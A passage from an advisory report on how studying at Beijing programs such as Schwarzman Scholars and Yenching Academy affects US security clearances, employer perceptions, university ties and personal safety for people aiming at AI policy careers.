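The people in the sample also differ from a typical former student. Most of the China-related denials cited the risk that Beijing could pressure an applicant's friends or relatives, which is much lower for an American with no family in China. The 61% figure should still concern someone who marries a Chinese citizen or has parents in China. It covers only contractors, so it is weak evidence about the CIA or the State Department, and the data end before US-China relations worsened in the 2020s.

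Some lawyers doubt that the fear of coercion has any basis. A 2017 report from a Pentagon research center, which Bloomberg Businessweek cites, covered 141 US convictions for espionage and related crimes between 1980 and 2015. Coercion was not a strong motive in any of them, including the 22 that involved China. This is good evidence against assuming that a foreign government could use any relative to coerce someone. It does not show that foreign contacts are harmless, because Guideline B also covers persuasion and inducement, and vetting may have kept out some people whom a foreign government could have coerced.

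### Delay and partial clearance

An applicant can win a clearance case and still lose the job because the decision took too long. Published cases took longer than most because they went to a judge, but they show how long a contested case can take.

| Case | Main tie to China | Application to statement of reasons | Application to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-04461 | Seven years' residence and a master's | 5 years 2 months | 5 years 11 months | Cleared, 2016 |
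| 20-01188 | Wife's family | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 2 months | Denied, 2022 |
| 25-00122 | Business with former students | 2 years | 2 years 11 months | Cleared, 2026 |
| 25-01093 | Parents | 10 months | 1 year 7 months | Denied, 2026 |

The policy analyst's employer kept him on for nearly six years while he waited for his clearance. A new graduate whose job depends on the clearance is unlikely to be kept on that long.

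A security clearance can also come with a ban on diplomatic assignments in China. The historian Andrew Bacevich, writing for the Boston broadcaster GBH, described a former doctoral student who had lived in China for several years and won a Boren Fellowship, which pays for study of languages and regions important to national security in return for work in the federal government. The student passed the Foreign Service's selection process and, after a 570-day investigation, received a top secret clearance. But the clearance barred him from assignments in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, the places he knew best. Bacevich expected that the student would never get an appointment.

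The State Department gave no reason. Bacevich suspected the reason was the man's Chinese wife, who had joined the Communist Party at 21 as a condition of a funded master's place. He was writing in support of his own student, but if he was right, the marriage mattered more than the studies. 80,000 Hours argues that the Boren fellowship's preference for China is a sign of official favor. This case gave reason to doubt that even before the government suspended Boren funding for the PRC, because the State Department would not let the man use expertise that another part of the government had paid for.

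Such limits, called assignment restrictions, affected 166 State Department employees in 2015 and 307 in 2017, according to CNN's *Asian American diplomats say discrimination holds them back*. They could also bar employees in Washington from working on a country. CNN spoke to a former diplomat who had studied in China and had family there. She waited almost three years for a clearance, while a classmate with a very similar background got one in six months. She thought she waited longer because her name and face seemed more Chinese. One comparison cannot prove that, but it suggests that study in China alone did not cause her delay.

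In March 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the department would stop attaching assignment restrictions to clearances. It kept a separate review of individual postings where the intelligence threat is high. That review could still keep a China specialist out of Beijing, so a future diplomat may want to ask how it works now.

### The cost of the fear itself

Many Americans now avoid study in China because they believe it will keep them from getting a security clearance. USCET reported this in March 2026 after consulting more than 50 organizations and individuals, including the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also found that agencies that need people with China experience are struggling to recruit them, partly because good candidates expect a denial or a long wait.

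USCET exists to promote educational exchange, the US Embassy in Beijing paid for the work, and Yenching Academy helped host its meetings in Beijing. But USCET's working group also included a former senior CIA official and the State Department's former China coordinator, not only people who run exchanges. USCET has good evidence on what students believe and what agencies complain about, but it did not measure how often former students fail to get clearances.

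The fear is partly justified, since long waits do happen. But a student with no family in China is wrong to assume that one year there means certain rejection. If enough people make that mistake, those who go and get cleared will have less competition for jobs that require both a clearance and knowledge of China. USCET wants agencies to explain which kinds of engagement raise concerns. That would help students more than general reassurance.

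### What to do before, during and after

Students who hope to work for a particular agency should ask its recruiters about study in China before accepting a place. Recruiters cannot promise a clearance, but they may explain how the agency treats recent residence abroad. Time in an established program is easier to verify than an informal stay, because the university can confirm dates, housing and funding years later. Students should keep a copy of the terms of every scholarship, especially one that includes Chinese public money, since the policy analyst's case depended partly on the conditions of his scholarships.

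While abroad, students should keep a record of their addresses, travel dates, jobs and close foreign contacts. ClearanceJobs also advises them to avoid business ties and financial obligations, and to think about the consequences before starting a romance. They should close Chinese bank accounts before leaving China. The policy analyst had less than $50 in two accounts and could not close them without going back. Breaking Chinese law can count against an applicant, and so can doing something legal in China but illegal in the United States.

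The only safe course is to disclose everything the form covers. Deliberate omission is a separate ground for denial under Guideline E (personal conduct), so hiding even a harmless friendship can become evidence of dishonesty. Someone who has left something out should correct it before an investigator finds it, because the Security Executive Agent treats prompt, good-faith correction as mitigation.

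Applicants also have reason to keep copies of what they submit and notes of what they tell investigators. Wei Su, an Army scientist profiled by Bloomberg Businessweek, lost his clearance in 2016 because the Pentagon believed he had concealed contacts with two former classmates from China. He had disclosed them, but the investigators' reports were wrong. By the time the Pentagon withdrew its decision in 2019, he had retired.

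### Vetting in the UK

British applicants go through a separate system, and US decisions can't be used to predict its results. The two main levels are Security Check, for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for top secret material. Departments usually look for about five years' UK residence for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, though they can make exceptions. A year in Beijing can therefore raise questions about residence as well as contacts, and a British student should ask the department they hope to join how it would count the time.

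## What other costs come with a Chinese degree?

A Beijing degree can have drawbacks even for people who never apply for a clearance. One is that it can hurt their reputation, because some critics think studying at a Chinese state university means working with the Communist Party.

### Schwarzman Scholars and the party

In *The Moral Hazard of Dealing With China* (The Atlantic, January 2020), the journalist Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian argued that Schwarzman Scholars is especially open to pressure from the Chinese Communist Party because it has no American university as a partner. Its host, Tsinghua, must follow Chinese law and depends on the Chinese government for funding. Its main tie to the United States is the foundation of Stephen Schwarzman, who has large business interests in China. She saw nobody in this arrangement who could set limits if conditions got worse.

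She also described ties to the United Front, the party's network for gaining influence over people outside it, including foreigners. In September 2015, Tsinghua held a seminar on how to admit the first class. A senior official from the United Front Work Department attended, along with people from the Central Party School and the Communist Youth League. The program's founding dean, David Daokui Li, had sat on a national advisory body that belongs to the United Front. In 2018 the program co-hosted a conference where a deputy minister of the United Front Work Department spoke.

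A spokesperson told Allen-Ebrahimian that party officials' role in choosing the Chinese students was "part of the program design," because the founders wanted China to pick its own future leaders. The spokesperson added that the program's US office had never dealt with the United Front. Allen-Ebrahimian thought the party influenced only the choice of Chinese students. Former students told her class discussion was mostly free, although Chinese professors and classmates could not always say what they thought.

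Her evidence is therefore strong on how Chinese students get in, which the program confirmed, but much weaker on why an employer should distrust an American graduate. She also accepted that nobody could run such a prominent program in China without people the party trusts. That trust also makes the college useful for AI policy. Its current dean, Xue Lan, could hardly have led a national expert committee on AI without it, so students who want his introductions have to accept being associated with someone the party trusts.

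The program's choice of speaker for its 2019 graduation is awkward for anyone who plans to work on AI. It invited Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the AI company SenseTime. The New York Times had reported that SenseTime helped develop facial recognition that can pick out members of ethnic minorities. Dozens of students asked for another speaker, but the program refused, saying it would be rude to withdraw the invitation. Tang used his speech to call the reports "fake news." Four months later the US government put SenseTime on its Entity List of organizations that American companies can't sell to without special approval.

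In Open to Debate's *Is It Ethical to Cooperate with Chinese State Institutions*, the analyst Isaac Stone Fish says that people who engage with Tsinghua are engaging with the party that runs the camps in Xinjiang. The journalist Joanna Chiu replies that cutting ties with state institutions means cutting ties with Chinese people. Stone Fish's argument would rule out Yenching and most track-two dialogues as well as Schwarzman Scholars because, as 80,000 Hours notes, nearly all Chinese universities and think tanks have government ties. Someone who accepts it should probably not work on cooperation with China at all.

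According to Times Higher Education's *Have Schwarzman scholarships helped change views on China?* (2026), the program aims to give its students a "more nuanced view" of the country. A suspicious employer may take that to mean sympathy for Beijing. Ng (2026) reports in *Should young Americans study in China?* that Kevin Chen, a researcher in Singapore, thinks China invites young Americans in the hope of gaining such sympathy. Published work that criticizes Beijing where warranted would probably reassure such an employer more than any description of the program.

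Schwarzman's name can also cause trouble for reasons unrelated to China. Kelly (2021), in *After Capitol Riots, Billionaire's 'Scholars' Confront Their Benefactor*, reports that Schwarzman was close to Donald Trump during Trump's first term and that some of the scholars spoke out against Schwarzman after the attack on the Capitol.

### Pressure on American universities

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026). By late October the universities had taken more than 80 steps to end partnerships. Virginia Tech, for instance, will close its joint undergraduate program with Xidian University after this academic year, although it had planned to let enrolled students continue until 2029 (IANS, *US university fast-tracks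 closure of joint programme with Chinese institution*, 2026). The Pentagon now considers the partnerships it was worried about "fully mitigated" (Custer, *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success*, 2026).

Some universities have also cancelled ordinary study abroad programs in China. In August 2026 the University of Pennsylvania, citing new Defense Department regulations, told students they could no longer attend its program at Fudan University in Shanghai, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Abrupt cancellation of China study abroad program leaves Penn students scrambling* (2026). The University of North Carolina also ended its China program. Rosie Levine and Rush Doshi write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts* (2026) that new federal restrictions are so unclear that some universities see even undergraduate exchanges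 as too risky.

The Pentagon's order threatens universities' funding, but it does not cancel anyone's degree or stop Americans from enrolling directly at a Chinese university. Schwarzman Scholars takes direct applications and has no American partner university whose funding the Pentagon could threaten. Allen-Ebrahimian saw the lack of an American partner as a weakness in dealing with Beijing, but it now protects the program from pressure from Washington.

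Yenching is more exposed, because an American partner university that wants fewer ties to China could stop nominating its students and alumni. Applicants should ask their fellowship office about this well before the deadline. The order could also affect graduates who take research jobs at American universities, where joint work with a former professor in Beijing may now need approval or be impossible.

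Some states have gone further in restricting their public universities. A Florida law restricts grants from and partnerships with seven countries, including China. Universities that were unsure whether they could still take Chinese graduate students held back offers while they waited for an answer, according to ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024). USCET found that state laws had led public universities to cancel study trips and ban orders of books and datasets from China. A graduate who wants to do a doctorate on Chinese AI policy may therefore have more freedom at a private university.

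Congress can also put pressure on universities without passing a law. In a September 2024 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused US-China university partnerships of helping to train Chinese researchers in AI and semiconductors. Georgia Tech moved to end its partnerships in China within a month, according to *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026). The committee objected to Chinese researchers learning from Americans, which applies poorly to an American studying public policy in Beijing, but a busy congressional office may not draw that distinction.

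### What employers think

The evidence on how employers regard these degrees is anecdotal. 80,000 Hours bases its warning about Western government jobs on what it has "been told" by people it doesn't name, and adds that even a visit to China might count against an applicant. It is unsure how much having spent time in China hurts a person's chances at think tanks. It also suspects that some Western companies avoid dealing with China for fear of bad publicity, which could leave fewer openings for China advisers at AI companies. It is even less clear how congressional offices treat such applicants.

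Other anecdotes are more encouraging. Levine earned her master's at Yenching, later worked on China at the US Institute of Peace, and now runs USCET. Her career, like those of the Schwarzman graduates who worked at the Pentagon and Brookings, shows that the degree is not always disqualifying, but it is hard to tell how often it hurts applicants because those who are turned down rarely learn why. Applicants can get better evidence by asking a few people who hire for the jobs they want, as 80,000 Hours also recommends.

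Graduates may also attract the FBI's attention. According to ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019), agents questioned at least five Americans who had studied at Yenching, over about two years, to find out whether Chinese intelligence had recruited them. That is a noticeable number for a program that takes fewer than 30 Americans a year. Being questioned doesn't mean being accused, but it can frighten a recent graduate, who may want to speak to a lawyer before answering.

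### Chinese nationals and Chinese Americans

This suspicion probably affects people of Chinese origin most, although there is little evidence outside formal vetting. 80,000 Hours reports more scrutiny of people with close ties to China in some American settings, including jobs that need no clearance. Its main example is a sharp rise in investigations of researchers with such ties, which the law firm Nixon Peabody observed in early 2025. That example is about research, not policy, but 80,000 Hours still advises Chinese people considering work as China analysts at US think tanks to weigh the political situation carefully.

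Schwarzman Scholars has confirmed that party officials help select its Chinese scholars, so a wary employer may wonder what the officials were looking for, and an individual graduate has no good way to answer that. Chinese graduates who want to move into technical work through postgraduate study in AI in the UK also need security vetting, which has been required for Chinese students in that field since September 2020.

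Chinese Americans can face suspicion in China as well as at home. The State Department has warned that Americans of Chinese heritage may face extra scrutiny and harassment in China.

### Jobs after the degree

A graduate's next job can matter more than the degree. A master's student mostly takes classes for a year or two, while an employee works toward an organization's goals and may handle its technology.

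80,000 Hours warns that Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime are under US trade restrictions, and that working at one of them could make it harder to get a US clearance later or to join sensitive projects with American partners. The same applies to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the US Commerce Department accused of seeking advanced technology for military use. BAAI is also one of the Chinese institutions most active in international cooperation on AI safety, so it is one of the best places in Beijing for someone who wants to help the two countries cooperate, but working there may limit their options in Washington.

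The restrictions apply to trade, so they do not by themselves bar Americans from working at these organizations. An engineer could still break export rules by sharing controlled American technology with a listed employer, and should get legal advice before starting the job. Students need to think about this while still in Beijing, because Z.ai's links to Tsinghua could make it easy to take an internship at the company without noticing the legal risk.

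80,000 Hours expects former journalists at foreign news outlets to have less trouble than people who worked for organizations tied to the Chinese government. Its example is Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for Reuters and The Wall Street Journal between 1998 and 2005 and became US deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he left China when US-China relations were much better, so his career is weak evidence about someone who leaves in 2028.

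An analyst can also lose access to China, and with it much of the value of having studied there, because Beijing sanctions their employer. In March 2021, after the EU and UK had sanctioned Chinese officials, China sanctioned European and British politicians, scholars and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, the leading European think tank on China. The sanctions barred their targets from traveling to China or doing business with it. Applicants to MERICS may want to ask whether the sanctions still apply and whether its staff can get visas.

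### Safety, research and speech in China

In November 2024 the State Department lowered its travel advice for mainland China to "exercise increased caution," the second-lowest of four levels. It still warned about exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country. According to Levine and Doshi, by September 2026 the US government had designated two American academics as wrongfully detained after they traveled to China for academic purposes, one of them in August. Students should check the current advice before they accept a place and again before they fly.

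Such cases are rare. Officials and academics told USCET that incidents affecting American students and scholars are "extremely rare," and Levine and Doshi say that the vast majority of Americans who study in China have no trouble. These two judgments aren't independent, because Levine organized the USCET report, and she is also a Yenching graduate. Neither judgment includes a count of incidents. But USCET also consulted US security agencies, which have little reason to play down the danger.

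About 2,000 Americans study in China each year, so two detentions among them would be roughly one in a thousand. The risk to a master's student is probably lower, because the detained Americans were academics and many scholars visit without enrolling as students. An applicant may still decide that a very small chance of a very long detention is too much. Neysun Mahboubi, who directs a University of Pennsylvania project on US-China relations, says officials from both countries often dismiss the cases as a minuscule share and don't see how anxious people already are.

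Xi Jinping did little to calm them in the fall of 2026, when he invited 100,000 young Americans to visit over five years. He gave no public assurances about their safety, and neither government's account of the summit mentioned any, according to *Should young Americans study in China?*

Limits on research are much more common than detentions. *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?* (Chen, 2026) reports that China has tightened its controls on visiting scholars and made visas harder to get. USCET found that Beijing refuses some Americans visas because of the work they do, and that censorship affects official data, the media and universities. How much a student can do varies by subject and institution, and many Chinese scholars still want to help. A thesis comparing drafts of an AI regulation is likely to cause less trouble than one on police use of facial recognition in Xinjiang. It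 helps to agree on a topic early with a supervisor in Beijing, since people there know which archives and interviews are still possible.

Students in China also have to be careful about what they say. USCET wants universities to tell students before they leave that China tightly restricts speech, assembly and religion, and to teach them how to protect their devices and messages. Stone Fish wants universities to be equally frank. He lived in China from 2006 to 2011 but had last visited in 2019, and his company sells assessments of China risk, so students should also ask recent graduates of the programs. Students may have to stay cautious after they graduate, because an analyst who hopes to return to China has a reason to soften what they publish. That can make their work worse even if the Chinese government never complains.

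USCET also says that Chinese intelligence officers have approached American students and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. One recruit, Glenn Duffie Shriver, had studied in Shanghai as an undergraduate and went back after he graduated. There he met Chinese intelligence officers by answering an advertisement for someone to write a paper on US-China relations. They encouraged him to find a US government job and paid him about $70,000. He failed the Foreign Service exam twice and then applied to the CIA. In October 2010 he pleaded guilty in federal court in Virginia to conspiring to give the officers national defense information, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

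The first offer looked harmless because people in policy often write short papers for money. A Schwarzman or Yenching student who gets a similar offer should find out who is paying and why before writing anything. They should tell the US embassy if the answers are vague or the client starts asking about government jobs.
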